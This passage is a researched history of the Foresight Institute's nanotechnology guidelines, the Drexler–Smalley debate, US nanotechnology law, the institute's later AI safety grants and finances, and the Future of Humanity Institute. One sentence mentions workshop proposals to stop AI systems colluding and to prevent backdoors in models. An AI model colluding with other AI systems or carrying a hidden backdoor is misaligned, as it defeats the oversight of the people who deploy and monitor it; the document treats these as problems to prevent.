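The institute's most direct attempt at governance began at a twelve-person workshop in Monterey, California, on 19–21 February 1999. Reynolds, a University of Tennessee law professor who attended, writes that the participants came from scientific, defence, environmental and legal backgrounds. But they included all three of the institute's founders, as well as Merkle and Neil Jacobstein, who chaired the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing. The other six were Philippe Van Nedervelde, Pat Parker, Ed Niehaus, Mark Miller, Tanya Jones and Greg Burch. None of the prominent chemists who doubted Drexler attended.

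Their model was the safety guidelines that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had issued for recombinant DNA in the 1970s. Scientists had helped write those rules before any accident, and privately funded laboratories followed them voluntarily. But the NIH paid for much of the research and could refuse money to a laboratory that broke the rules, whereas the Foresight Institute had no such power over anyone. Biologists were also already splicing genes when they wrote their rules, while nobody could build an assembler in 1999.

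The institute published version 3.7, the first public version, in June 2000 as the *Foresight Guidelines*. The central rule was that artificial replicators must not be able to copy themselves in a natural, uncontrolled environment. To ensure this, the *Guidelines* suggested that a replicator could depend on an artificial "vitamin" not found in nature, so that it would stop working if it escaped. It could lack instructions of its own and work only while it received a broadcast signal. It could also have a built-in expiry date. Replicating systems were also to leave an audit trail.

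Another rule was meant to stop replicators from evolving. Organisms evolve because a cell can often survive a small copying error and pass it on. The drafters wanted designers to encrypt a replicator's blueprint so that any error would scramble all of it. A faulty copy could then build nothing, so no mutant line could start. Dyson told Freitas and Merkle that encryption was the most interesting idea in the document, and wondered whether cells had evolved something like it against viruses. Dyson also thought that the rules might be "a bit too cautious", though people could relax them later.

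To persuade developers to comply, the drafters proposed offering cheaper insurance to those who did and restricting access to the core technology for those who didn't. They declined to endorse any treaty, arguing that a ban that was 99.99 per cent effective would leave development to the 0.01 per cent who ignored it. This is a fair objection to bans, but it applies at least as strongly to voluntary guidelines, which the same 0.01 per cent would also ignore.

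An essay by Bill Joy in the April 2000 issue of *Wired* affected the timing of publication. It appeared while the drafters were still debating whether the text was ready for wide release. Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems and a speaker at the 1989 conference, warned that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology could make humans an endangered species. The institute invited him to a session on the draft in May, where he suggested requiring developers to hold insurance. Version 3.7 came out in June.

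Version 4 of the *Foresight Guidelines*, from 2004, turned the rules into three scorecards, for professionals, companies and governments. Users gave themselves between 0 and 5 on each item, up to totals of 40, 40 and 55 respectively, and nobody checked the scores. Drexler and Chris Phoenix had argued in a paper that year that a factory of specialised machines, each making parts for larger ones, could do everything that free-standing replicators could, more simply and safely, and that a machine removed from the factory would be as harmless as a light bulb out of its socket. The new guidelines therefore told designers to avoid self-replicating machines altogether, a more important change than the scorecards.

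This improved the engineering argument and removed much of the case for fearing an accident. But it came after the public had associated nanotechnology with runaway robots for years, and a critic could fairly ask why a danger so prominent in 1986 was now unnecessary. A sixth draft in 2006 separated everyday nanoscale materials, whose main danger is toxicity, from factories and from replicators. It also conceded that a skilled and determined adversary could get round most guidelines and built-in controls.

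Few organisations adopted the guidelines. Zyvex, a Texas company that hoped to build assemblers, was the first corporate supporter, but it employed Merkle and Robert Freitas, who had both worked on the text. Its chief executive, James Von Ehr, wanted funding agencies to require researchers to pledge to follow the guidelines before receiving grants for advanced work. This would have given the guidelines the leverage over researchers that they lacked, but it did not become standard practice. Jacobstein, who led the revisions, wrote in *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development* (2006) that open discussion of long-term risks and possible regulation "made acceptance difficult".

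Reynolds gave the fullest legal assessment of the rules but, as a participant, was not neutral. Reynolds called them "only a start" and more like advice on how to write regulations than actual regulations. They were valuable partly because they were prepared in advance. Congress tends to discover a technology during a media scare and then legislate in a hurry, and earlier thinking might restrain it. The most carefully designed rules addressed accidents, but Reynolds considered deliberate abuse a bigger problem and expected built-in safeguards to help against it without preventing it.

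### The Drexler–Smalley exchange

In January 2000 President Clinton proposed the National Nanotechnology Initiative, which coordinates research across federal agencies. Smalley had been one of its leading advocates. The initiative's definition of nanotechnology covered work on matter at roughly 1 to 100 nanometres (billionths of a metre), which includes new coatings, particles and transistors as well as molecular machines. Jacobstein said that most of chemistry would qualify on size alone. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Nanotechnology Initiative* (2015), Congress provided about $20.9 billion for the initiative from 2001 to 2015, and very little of it went to anything like an assembler.

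Smalley raised two objections to the assembler in *Scientific American* in September 2001. He argued that an assembler would need to hold many atoms at once to control a reaction, and that its "fingers", themselves made of atoms, would be too fat to fit in the space. The fingers would also be sticky, because an atom that bonded to one might not come off. Drexler answered in an open letter in April 2003, and in December *Chemical & Engineering News*, the American Chemical Society's magazine, published the letter with three further replies. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) introduces the exchange.

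Drexler wrote in his letter that none of his proposals had ever involved such fingers. Assemblers would position whole reactive molecules, as enzymes and ribosomes do, and the atoms within each molecule would stay attached to their neighbours without being held. Smalley accepted that enzymes do precise chemistry but said that they need water, and that nothing that works in water can make steel, silicon or most of the other materials of modern industry. He added that if Drexler had in mind a dry equivalent of an enzyme, chemists had never seen one.

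Drexler replied that the factory would contain no enzymes. Conveyors and arms would bring the molecules together in a vacuum or near-vacuum and keep them away from sites where they might react wrongly. In his technical book *Nanosystems* (1992), Drexler had calculated that well-chosen reactions could run at about a million steps per second with very few errors. Smalley still objected that pushing two molecules together would usually produce the wrong reaction, just as pushing a boy and a girl together does not make them fall in love. He thought the list of reactions that would work reliably was bound to be "very, very short".

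Drexler and Smalley were each partly right. Drexler was right that the fat and sticky fingers were Smalley's invention. Smalley's claim about water was also too strong, since chemists had shown in the 1980s that some enzymes work in other liquids. The Foresight Institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology* reports that, six months after the exchange, Drexler complained that no scientist had been willing to endorse the claim. But Smalley's last objection survived, because experiments are needed to show how many useful reactions a mechanical arm can drive reliably, and Drexler answered with calculations.

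In his final letter, Smalley also explained why the dispute mattered to him. He had read essays by local schoolchildren, and in nearly half of the best ones the child assumed that self-replicating robots were possible. Most of these children were deeply worried. "You and people around you have scared our children," Smalley wrote. Drexler suspected that the real fear was for research budgets, and argued that calming the public with false claims of impossibility would eventually cause a worse backlash. Smalley's worry helps explain why researchers who depended on public money wanted nothing to do with assemblers, though it has no bearing on whether assemblers can work.

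### The 2003 nanotechnology act

Congress was meanwhile putting the initiative into law. On 9 April 2003 Peterson testified at a hearing of the House Committee on Science, published as *The Societal Implications of Nanotechnology* (2003). Peterson made one request, for a feasibility review in which supporters and critics of molecular manufacturing would put their cases to unbiased physicists. Without it, nobody would fund a serious project or a useful study of the consequences. The request was sensible, and it was also confident, since a negative verdict would have badly damaged the institute.

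Another witness, the Rice University chemist Vicki Colvin, called invisible nanorobots a distraction from the question of whether nanomaterials were toxic. She estimated that less than 1 per cent of federal nanotechnology money went to studies of social, ethical and environmental effects, and proposed raising the share to 5 per cent. Colvin's concern was much more immediate than Peterson's, because sunscreens already contained nanoparticles.

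The House passed its bill in May by 405 votes to 19, after a debate that centred on the technology's possible effects on society, according to the American Institute of Physics's *House Passes Nanotechnology Bill* (2003). The bill included a study of safe nanotechnology whose wording, Freitas and Merkle write, drew on the Foresight Guidelines. They add that the final law replaced this with a study of "molecular self-assembly", which is only half right. The law did order that study, but the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade § 7506* also contains a second one, on responsible development, which kept most of the items listed in the House version.

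| Topic in the House bill | In the final act |
|---|---|
| Self-replicating nanoscale machines | Kept |
| Release of such machines into nature | Kept |
| Distribution of molecular manufacturing development | Dropped |
| Encryption | Kept |
| Defensive technologies | Kept |
| Nanotechnology as "human brain extenders" | Reworded as enhancing human intelligence |
| Use in developing artificial intelligence | Kept |

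Encryption is an odd topic for a law about materials research, and its inclusion makes sense mainly if it came from the rule about scrambled blueprints. The last two topics probably came from other sources. Semiconductor Digest's *Nanotech bill picks up some passengers, moves on to full House* reports that Brad Sherman, a California congressman, had added an amendment on "nonhuman intelligence". The institute's ideas did enter the law, but only as subjects for one study, and nobody was obliged to act on its findings.

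The final act omitted the provision the institute wanted most. An earlier version had called for a study of the technical merits of molecular manufacturing, with a timeline and a research agenda if the idea proved sound. According to an article in The New Atlantis, an official of the NanoBusiness Alliance, a trade association, admitted that the group had asked Senator John McCain's staff to remove the study. Companies selling coatings and particles had little to gain from an official inquiry into self-replicating machines. Peterson told Nanotechnology Now that "entrenched interests" were to blame. President Bush signed the act on 3 December 2003, two days after the Drexler–Smalley exchange appeared.

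### The 2006 review and the 2007 roadmap

Read literally, the new question was almost trivial, since manufacturers already routinely used self-assembly to make products such as semi-permeable membranes. The National Research Council, the arm of the US National Academies that carried out the study, interpreted the question more broadly. In February 2005 it held a workshop on the feasibility of molecular manufacturing, where Jacobstein discussed the guidelines. Drexler's supporters therefore got some of the hearing they thought they had lost.

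The National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006) found that nobody could yet reliably predict which reactions molecular manufacturing systems could carry out, how fast they would run or how many errors they would make. Smalley and Drexler had left a similar question open. The report did not find molecular manufacturing impossible, and it recommended experiments to test the theory. The Foresight Institute's *National Academies nanotechnology report calls for experimentation toward molecular manufacturing* welcomed the result as "quite good compared to previous reports", but the council's report did not bring about the large, coordinated engineering project that Drexler had called for.

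The institute, which had renamed itself the Foresight Nanotech Institute in 2005, then tried to write the research agenda itself. It worked with Battelle, a non-profit research organisation that helps to run several US national laboratories, to produce a technology roadmap, published in 2007. Battelle gave the project technical credibility and access to working scientists, which the institute could not have supplied alone. The federal initiative did not commission the roadmap. The Waitt Family Foundation, the charity of a co-founder of the computer maker Gateway, gave the first large grant, and Sun Microsystems also contributed.

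The technical papers in the Foresight Institute's *Working Group Proceedings Nanotechnology Roadmap* (2007) are very different from *Engines of Creation*. John Randall of Zyvex Labs, for example, discusses how to stop stray atoms from spoiling a structure during assembly. One method is to work with very pure materials in a very pure solvent or an ultra-high vacuum. Another is to cap each binding site with a temporary atom or molecule, which a later step removes when the site is due to react. The preferred term was now "atomically precise manufacturing", which described the goal without mentioning assemblers or replicators. Chemists could work on this without accepting Drexler's other beliefs. However, the roadmap did not redirect the national programme.

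### Influence on the field and its funding

On one reading, Drexler and the institute created both the field and its public funding. The best evidence comes from Smalley, who had good reason to play down Drexler's role. In the 2003 exchange, Smalley wrote that reading *Engines of Creation* in 1991 was "the trigger event" for his own work in nanotechnology, and praised the institute's contribution. He later became a leading advocate of the national initiative, which links the book to the public funding. The New Atlantis article goes further, arguing that politicians believed they were paying for Drexler's version of nanotechnology. It quotes a Texas congressman, Michael Burgess, on the coming "age of self-replication".

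That evidence supports a modest claim about the institute's influence better than a large one. Burgess spoke in November 2003, more than three years after Clinton had proposed the initiative. Congress also had other motives, including competition with Japan, South Korea and Europe and a forecast that the market would reach $1 trillion by 2015. Scientists had invented microscopes that could image and move single atoms, and had discovered fullerenes, without the institute's help. The word "nanotechnology" was not new either, as the Japanese engineer Norio Taniguchi had used it in 1974 for very precise machining. Without Drexler, governments would probably have paid for much of the same research, perhaps later and under other names. The institute's influence is also hard to separate from the book's. The book inspired Smalley, while the institute's more distinctive contribution was to give scattered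 specialists a conference and a prize.

The other reading is that the institute lost control of the field and the money as soon as either became valuable. The record supports this fairly clearly. By 2003 Drexler had given up the word "nanotechnology" and was using "molecular manufacturing" to avoid confusion. The federal definition allowed for his programme but gave it no priority, and a trade association was able to get a study removed that the institute had spent months seeking. The institute's own warnings contributed to this, because the idea of grey goo made nanotechnology famous and then gave scientists and companies a strong reason to keep their distance from the people who had raised it.

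Both readings are largely true, because they describe different stages. The institute was influential while nanotechnology was an idea that needed a name, a meeting place and some enthusiasm. It had much less to offer once researchers needed grants, which it could not provide, and public approval, which it seemed to threaten. The loss of control did harm if Drexler was right about the technology, because the United States then neglected something powerful because its name had become embarrassing. If Smalley was right, public money went where it could achieve something. Nobody has yet built a general-purpose assembler, which favours Smalley somewhat, but nobody has funded a project on the scale Drexler wanted.

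The guidelines may be good rules for replicators, but they remain untested because there have been no replicators to apply them to. Regulators did face the toxicity of ordinary nanoparticles, to which the first version of the guidelines gave little attention. In June 2009 the institute dropped "Nanotech" from its name, and its programmes later broadened to include AI.

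## The Foresight Institute's turn to AI

The Foresight Institute was a very small charity for several years after it dropped "Nanotech" from its name in 2009. ProPublica's *The Foresight Institute*, a summary of the institute's tax filings, puts revenue below $300,000 in every year from 2010 to 2016 except 2013. In 2017, when the institute held its first strategy meeting on AGI, revenue was about $455,000. By 2024 it had reached $9.36 million, and AI safety was the institute's largest expense.

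### Three meetings on AGI

Some researchers had begun to expect AGI sooner than before, and the institute wanted to discuss what governments might do about it. On 10 August 2017 it brought together 22 people in San Francisco from OpenAI, Google Brain, the Future of Humanity Institute, the Future of Life Institute and similar organisations. Allison Duettmann, who now runs the institute, summarised the meeting in *Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). The estimates she reports for when AGI would arrive range from 0 to 80 years. The estimates of zero relied on loose definitions, under which civilisation as a whole already counts as a superintelligence or some primitive AGI already exists. Many participants thought AGI could well come within 25 years, and the group took seriously a small chance that it would come in five to ten.

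The participants distrusted these numbers. They worried that people in a small intellectual circle repeat one person's estimate until it looks like several independent ones, which is close to Gordon's warning about cliques on Delphi panels. They concluded that safety work should be useful whether AGI came early or late, but that work that would matter if it came early deserved extra effort because it was more urgent. The institute's grant criteria still follow this reasoning.

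The participants' ideas for international cooperation were less practical. One was to sort AI systems into green, yellow and red categories, with self-improving systems in red. According to the report, inspectors could monitor hardware fairly easily but would struggle with software. Another was to enforce a treaty with a smart contract, a program that carries out an agreement automatically. If a country broke the treaty, the program might release its national secrets. The participants recognised that hackers could attack such a program, and governments also seem unlikely to agree to it.

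Participants had a say in the next topic. In *Artificial General Intelligence*, their report on the 2018 meeting, Duettmann, Afanasjeva and colleagues (2020) write that 72 per cent of respondents to a workshop survey wanted to discuss coordination, especially between the great powers. The institute still decided whom to invite. About fifty people took part, including Jaan Tallinn, who later became one of its donors. None gave an affiliation in mainland China, and Duettmann and colleagues acknowledge that their own backgrounds were mostly Western. They advised starting with low-stakes cooperation that could set a precedent. This was sensible advice, but a meeting without Chinese institutions could not start any such cooperation. The 2019 meeting had one participant from Tsinghua University in Beijing. No participant in any of the three years listed a government as a current employer.

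Some people who attended these meetings later had influence in AI companies. Tom Brown, then at Google Brain, attended the first two and co-founded Anthropic in 2021. Miles Brundage attended the first and later led policy research at OpenAI. Attendance lists cannot show whether the meetings changed anyone's mind. The 2019 discussions followed the Chatham House Rule, under which people may repeat what they heard but not who said it. The rule encourages frankness but makes influence harder to trace.

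Duettmann, Karp and colleagues (2019), in *Artificial General Intelligence*, suggested exploring whether AI papers should include a section on unintended consequences. In 2020 NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, began requiring authors to discuss the broader impact of their work. But other computer scientists had publicly proposed something similar in 2018, so the conference's organisers could have got the idea from them rather than from the institute.

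### A preference for many AIs

The 2017 group disagreed about whether the world would be safer with one actor far ahead in AI (a unipolar world) or with several about equally capable (a multipolar one). By 2019 the institute's leaders favoured a multipolar world. Duettmann, Christine Peterson and the computer scientist Mark Miller presented a plan called Intelligent Voluntary Cooperation, which they later developed into a book, *Gaming the Future*. They wanted many AI systems with different goals to trade and cooperate with people and one another, while secure computers prevented any of them from using force or theft.

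The plan resembles Drexler's Comprehensive AI Services, a proposal in which many specialised AI services do the work that people usually expect of a single AGI. Drexler thought of the services as tools, while Intelligent Voluntary Cooperation also covers the possibility that some become agents with their own goals.

This preference predates the institute's AI funding. Miller and Drexler had written in 1988 about using markets to coordinate software, and Miller and Peterson had both helped draft the institute's nanotechnology guidelines. The institute's leaders therefore probably brought the idea to the donors, though the donors may have chosen the institute because they liked the idea.

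### From workshops to grants

From 2020 the yearly meetings focused more on computer security and cryptography, fields in which the institute already knew many of the specialists. About fifty people attended a workshop in 2023. Foresight Institute (2023), a fundraising brochure, lists Miller, Jan Leike of OpenAI and an Anthropic researcher among the speakers. Working groups proposed using cryptography to stop AI systems from colluding and looked for ways to prevent backdoors in models.

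In August 2023 the institute began making its own grants. It announced that it had received funding for three areas it considered underexplored, and expected to give away $1–1.2 million a year. The areas were security and cryptography for AI; multipolar scenarios, including simulations of interactions among many AI systems; and neurotechnology, including whole-brain emulation (running a working copy of a particular brain on a computer).

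The third area rests on the argument that a copy of a human mind would start with human values, so nobody would have to program them in. A cheaper "lo-fi" version would train a model on years of recordings of someone's behaviour. The argument has an obvious weakness, since people with human values have done terrible things, and a copied person could think faster than everyone else and make more copies of itself. Emulation might also arrive much later than AGI, which would defeat its purpose.

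In an appeal for more money, the institute reported that it had funded ten projects for $440,000 and had turned away 12 others that deserved support. It admitted that most of the funded projects might disappoint, or that its three areas might not matter, in which case even successful projects would achieve little. The second risk is more serious because careful selection of projects can't reduce it. Late in 2024 the institute added a fourth area, automated research and forecasting, and raised its budget to $1.5–2 million a year, according to its *New Funding Category Open in Foresight's AI Safety Grants*.

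### The 2024 accounts

The Foresight Institute reported $9.61 million in support and revenue in its audited accounts for 2024. The figure in its tax filing is slightly lower, mainly because it excludes unrealised investment gains.

| Item | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Total support and revenue | $9.61 million | |
| Cryptocurrency restricted to AI safety and an endowment | $4.49 million | 47% of support and revenue |
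| Total expenses | $3.75 million | |
| AI safety programme | $1.52 million | 41% of expenses |
| Total restricted assets at year end | $4.21 million | |
| Endowment for whole-brain emulation | $2.03 million | 48% of restricted assets |
| AI safety | $1.42 million | 34% of restricted assets |
| Feynman Prizes in nanotechnology | $0.42 million | 10% of restricted assets |
| Fellowship | $0.34 million | 8% of restricted assets |

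The table shows how far the institute had moved from its original subject. Its total restricted assets were only $412,722 at the start of 2024, so most of the brain-emulation endowment must have arrived during the year. Donors attached conditions to about 87 per cent of what they gave in 2024. The institute also recorded meeting donors' conditions on $3.31 million, equal to 88 per cent of its total spending. This dependence on restricted funding limits how quickly the institute can change direction, even if its staff want to.

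The institute's accounts cannot show whether the institute or its donors first proposed the focus on AI. A gift restricted to AI safety is recorded the same way whether a donor insisted on the subject or the institute asked for the money to expand a programme it had already planned. The accounts also omit the donors' names and how narrowly each donor defined the purpose of the gift.

The order of events suggests the institute set much of the agenda itself. It had held meetings on AI since 2017, and two of its first three grant areas grew out of those meetings and the views of its leaders. The evidence for this is weaker for brain emulation, because the institute held its first workshop on the subject only in 2023 and a large endowment followed a year later.

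The institute also explicitly offered donors a role in planning. Its 2023 brochure invited people who gave at least $30,000 a year to meet its core team regularly, "co-design our program" and explore small projects of their choosing. In its appeal for the AI grants, it offered to let funders support only one of the three areas. These offers make it unsafe to assume that the staff decided everything, though they don't prove that any donor changed a decision.

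The institute's general rule is to convert most gifts of cryptocurrency into dollars as soon as it reasonably can. According to its accounts, however, it still held $3.04 million in cryptocurrency at the end of 2024, about a third of its total assets. Most of this was bitcoin, so the institute's ability to make grants depended partly on bitcoin's price.

### Known donors

The largest donors are mostly anonymous. The institute has mentioned a recurring donation of about $1 million a year for the grants without saying who gives it, and nobody has publicly said they gave the cryptocurrency in the accounts. *AI for Science & Safety Nodes*, the institute's 2026 call for proposals, names three funders of its AI hubs besides private donors: Protocol Labs, which develops decentralised internet technology, and the investment firms Gigafund and 100 Plus Capital. Protocol Labs had an evident interest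 in the institute's preference for decentralised systems. Sonia Arrison, one of the institute's directors, is at 100 Plus Capital, according to the institute's *About* page.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which advises a few wealthy donors on grants, lists $80,000 for the Foresight Institute in 2022, $51,000 in 2024 and $175,000 in 2025, all from Jaan Tallinn. In 2026 Tallinn gave $769,000 and pledged up to $293,000 more if the institute raised money elsewhere. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, gave $51,000 in the same round.

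All these grants were for general support, so Tallinn has less control over particular projects than the anonymous donors of restricted gifts have. But even without the matching pledge, the 2026 grants were more than four times as large as the 2025 one, so keeping his support became much more important to the institute.

### The 2025 and 2026 calls for proposals

Foresight Institute's *Guidelines and Policies* (2025) set out the institute's largest plans for the programme, with awards of $4.5–5.5 million a year. The institute's AI safety balance at the end of 2024 was $1.42 million, so this budget depended on new donations or money from elsewhere in the institute. By mid-2026 the yearly figure had fallen to about $3 million, and the institute was offering smaller grants for a wider range of subjects. It then issued another call with a deadline of 31 October.

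| | 2025 | 2026, June deadline | 2026, October deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topics | Automated research and forecasting; security; safe multi-agent scenarios; neurotechnology | AI for security; private AI; decentralised and cooperative AI; science and forecasting; neuroscience; longevity; nanotechnology | Local computing; coordination and accountability; AI-led biology, neuroscience and nanotechnology |
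| Yearly total | $4.5–5.5 million | About $3 million | Not stated |
| Typical grant | $10,000 to over $300,000 | $10,000–100,000 | $30,000–100,000 |
| Location | Remote | Hubs in San Francisco and Berlin | The same hubs, with a partner hub in Cape Town |

The hubs changed the programme as much as the budget did. A listing of the 2025 call, *Request for Proposals, AI Safety Grant*, describes the opportunity as remote and global. In 2026 the institute gave strong priority to people who would work in person at its hubs, where it offers free office space and computing power. For the June deadline, it did not consider applicants who wanted only money, except in exceptional cases. The preference for in-person work may well increase collaboration, but it disadvantages people who can't easily move to California or Germany, an awkward result for a programme meant to spread AI capability more widely.

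The October call, also titled *AI for Science & Safety Nodes*, has the most explicit criteria. Reviewers consider how far a project would reduce existential risk from AI and whether it could make progress before AGI if AGI arrives soon. The institute gives priority to projects with concrete milestones in the next one to three years. It also looks for capable teams, ambitious and risky ideas, and projects that use AI instead of large staffs. Grantees must publish their code, data and results openly. For the June deadline, the institute only preferred openness and allowed exceptions for specific reasons. The stricter rule is questionable for security research, because a tool that finds weaknesses in software can also help attackers.

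The same call covers automated nanotechnology, whole-brain emulation and biostasis, the preservation of bodies for possible revival. The institute had exempted nanotechnology and longevity from the AI safety criteria for the June deadline. The October criteria have no such exemption, so nanotechnology applicants would apparently have to explain how their work makes AI safer. The institute says a successful transition to advanced AI would make this research possible. That may justify wanting the transition to go well, but it doesn't give much reason to fund nanotechnology from an AI safety budget. A simpler explanation is that the institute still cares about its original subject and now expects AI to speed it up.

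### Who reviews the proposals

Staff first judge each proposal's quality and fit, and send strong ones to technical advisers. They may then send applicants written questions or arrange a short call. The institute expected this process to take about three months for the October deadline. Applicants may let the institute share their proposals with Lightcone Commons, which might offer additional money. Unsuccessful applicants get no individual feedback.

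The institute doesn't name its advisers in the call, although it was recruiting more of them by open application. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether any adviser doubts the value of decentralised AI or brain emulation. The staff have more control than the advisers, since they write the topics and remove weak or unsuitable proposals before an adviser sees them.

The field is also small enough for reviewers, directors and applicants to know one another. Miller, who co-wrote *Gaming the Future* with the institute's chief executive, appears on its list of past grantees under the software company Agoric. Dean Tribble, one of the institute's directors, is also at Agoric. These connections don't show that the institute treated Miller's application unfairly, and the institute does require successful applicants to confirm their connections to it. However, the call includes no rule for handling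 such connections, and publishing one would take little effort.

### Governance projects and their use

Much of the work the institute funds is technical, but some of it directly concerns governance. Past grantees include Lisa Thiergart of the Security Level 5 Task Force, which works on protecting AI models from the most capable state hackers. The group is named after the highest of five security levels that RAND proposed in 2024. Other grantees include OpenMined, which builds tools for studying private data without exposing it, and a researcher at the forecasting platform Metaculus. *Request for Proposals*, the institute's 2025 call on multi-agent security, cites doctoral research at Oxford and a platform for simulating conflict and cooperation among AI systems as examples of funded work.

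The 2018 meeting had recommended wider use of seL4, a small operating system core that its developers have mathematically proved correct. Gernot Heiser, who led much of that work at the University of New South Wales, later received a grant from the institute. With this grant, the institute backed one of its own recommendations with money, which it had never been able to do with its nanotechnology guidelines.

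The institute's lists of grantees give names and affiliations but no results, so readers can't tell from them whether a company or regulator used the work. Later funding is a weaker sign of success. Tallinn and Moskovitz gave Security Level 5 a total of $439,000 in 2026, which suggests that other funders also valued the work. But Tallinn also funds the institute and attended its 2018 meeting, so these grants are hardly independent evidence.

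The AI Objectives Institute, a non-profit that studies how AI could serve shared human aims, is a better example of the Foresight Institute's influence. One of its founders was the computer scientist Peter Eckersley, who had attended all three AGI meetings. In 2021 the Foresight Institute received $485,000 from Tallinn on behalf of the AI Objectives Institute, which by 2024 was receiving his grants directly. The meetings may not have inspired the new governance organisation, but the Foresight Institute gave it practical help, which is a more definite contribution than anything the published recommendations achieved.

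### Arguments over decentralised AI

Supporters of a multipolar world argue from the danger of concentrated power. If only one company or government had advanced AI, nobody could easily restrain it, and the history of dictatorships gives little reason to trust it. Trying to get such a lead would also be dangerous, because rivals who expected to lose permanently might attack first, perhaps with nuclear weapons. Duettmann, Peterson and Miller used this argument in 2019 against any project that would centralise AI.

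They also argued that decentralisation makes it less necessary to define human values. Civilisation already solves problems that no individual could, largely through voluntary exchange in which each side expects to gain by its own standards. If AI systems joined this process under the same rules, their builders would not have to agree on a complete account of what is good. In its 2026 call on *Coordination and accountability*, the institute similarly proposes that AI systems and people agree on boundaries they will all respect, so that each has something protected to fall back on if cooperation fails.

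The most familiar objection to a multipolar world is competition. Developers in a close race have a reason to neglect safety, while one with a large lead can slow down and still stay ahead. The institute's 2017 report gives this as the main argument for a unipolar world.

A second objection is that a multipolar world is stable over the long run only if defence usually beats attack, or if every victim could still retaliate. Suppose three countries have similar AI, and now and then one of them gains a weapon that works for a few months before the others learn to stop it. That country knows its rivals will have their own turns later, so it has a strong reason to attack while it can. The economist Robin Hanson led a session on problems of this kind in 2019, and the group considered it most urgent to address the possibility that small actors might become able to kill everyone.

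Voluntary exchange also protects people only while they have something to offer or enough power to defend what they own. If AI systems could do almost any job more cheaply, they might mostly trade with one another, and people could lose nearly all their influence even if every exchange were voluntary. Hanson's group listed this danger too, and the institute's supporters have no convincing answer to it. They can fairly reply that human influence would also shrink under a single powerful AI, but that doesn't show that exchange will keep AI serving human interests.

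The institute's plan to put computing power in the hands of individuals and communities would also make an agreement to limit AI harder to enforce if it spread powerful hardware among thousands of owners. In 2017 the institute's own participants noted that hardware was easier to monitor than software. The effect is negligible at the scale of these grants, but it would matter if the institute made local computing a real alternative to the large data centres.

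Much of the dispute depends on whether defence can keep up with attack, so the security grants are the strongest part of the programme. Better protection for computers would be valuable whether one organisation led in AI or many did. The case for funding decentralisation is weaker, because the institute has better arguments against a monopoly than for the safety of the alternative. It acknowledges that distributed systems have "their own complex failure modes". AI insurance and open governance could help people manage those failures, but the institute's October call offers smaller grants for them than for most of its other topics.

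## The Future of Humanity Institute and the Centre for the Governance of AI

K. Eric Drexler, whose book had given the Foresight Institute its purpose, joined the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at the University of Oxford in 2011. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had founded FHI in 2005 to study humanity's long-term prospects. It began with three years of funding and lasted until 2024. Its largest team, which studied how the world should govern advanced AI, left Oxford in 2021 and became the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), now an independent non-profit based in London.

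### How FHI chose its subjects

*Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024) is a history of the institute by one of its own researchers, who warns that it will not be unbiased. In 2006 Bostrom described FHI's agenda as "opportunistic", meaning that researchers would take up questions that they could analyse and on which new insight would most help humanity. By 2016 FHI had turned this into three tests. A question had to be critically important for humanity's future and unduly neglected, and the researchers needed some idea of how to make progress on it.

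Under these tests, a subject becomes less attractive as others take it up, and FHI did drop subjects. Its first major project, which the European Union funded from 2006 to 2008, dealt with the ethics of human enhancement, such as drugs that improve thinking. By 2010 the academic debate had settled into fixed positions, and the staff thought AI and global catastrophes mattered more.

AI became a main subject at FHI partly by accident. In 2009 Bostrom began a book on existential risk, and its chapter on AI grew into a separate book, *Superintelligence*, which became a bestseller in 2014. In January 2011 FHI held its first conference on AI, where the speakers included Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, then a new company. FHI soon hired two researchers to work on technical AI safety. Its large grants came years later, so donors greatly expanded FHI's work on AI but did not prompt it.

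### Who paid

| Source | Period | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| James Martin, through the Oxford school named after him | 2006–2012 | £1.3 million |
| The same school's programme on future technology | 2012–2014 | £1.2 million |
| A private donor, to supplement that programme | 2012–2014 | £225,000 |
| Amlin, a reinsurance company | 2013–2016 | £0.9 million |
| Other private individuals | Before 2016 | £760,000 |
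| Future of Life Institute | 2015 | $1.8 million |
| European Research Council | After 2014 | €2 million |
| Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) | 2017 | £1.6 million |
| Open Philanthropy | 2018 | £13.3 million |

In its early years, FHI had only three salaried researchers besides Bostrom, and they sometimes worked on less relevant subjects because a grant required it. Amlin, for example, wanted to know whether insurers that all relied on the same few catastrophe models might fail together. Sandberg calls this work useful but "not a natural fit".

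The 2018 grant was about three times the combined total of the table's first five rows. Sandberg describes Open Philanthropy's money as unrestricted, but much of the 2018 grant remained unspent because the Faculty of Philosophy, which housed FHI, had little administrative capacity for hiring and later stopped it altogether.

### The break with Oxford

Oxford's reputation had helped FHI study subjects that many academics found absurd. Bostrom wrote in a 2018 poem that at Oxford "our unusual proclivities are shielded from ridicule". FHI's staff advised British and UN officials, and a prime minister quoted *The Precipice*, a book on existential risk by FHI's Toby Ord, in a speech to the UN General Assembly. At its peak, just before the pandemic, FHI had about 40 staff.

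The university's rules were a poor fit for this group. Outside faculty members sat on appointment panels, and FHI found it nearly impossible to appoint senior people from other disciplines. One administrator jokingly defined a unit called the "Oxford" as 308 emails, the number it took to get one small grant into FHI's account after the funder and the university had both approved it.

In 2020 the faculty froze FHI's hiring and fundraising. Senior researchers and most of the junior ones left. In late 2023 the faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining contracts, and FHI closed on 16 April 2024.

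Sandberg blames "gradual suffocation" by bureaucracy but does not give the faculty's reasons for the freeze. A philosophy faculty might reasonably have worried about being responsible for dozens of people on short contracts, many of them working on subjects it could not judge. Sandberg also concedes that FHI invested too little in university politics, made serious missteps in communicating with other parts of Oxford, and kept an informal structure for too long as it grew.

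### Dafoe's agenda of 2018

The political scientist Allan Dafoe came to FHI in 2017 to set up its AI governance programme. The group had almost a dozen members when he described its still unfinished agenda in an 80,000 Hours interview, *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world*. In *AI Governance*, Dafoe (2018) defines the problem as devising global norms, policies and institutions to ensure that people develop and use advanced AI beneficially. On this view, AI safety concerns how engineers build a system, while AI governance concerns the institutions around those engineers.

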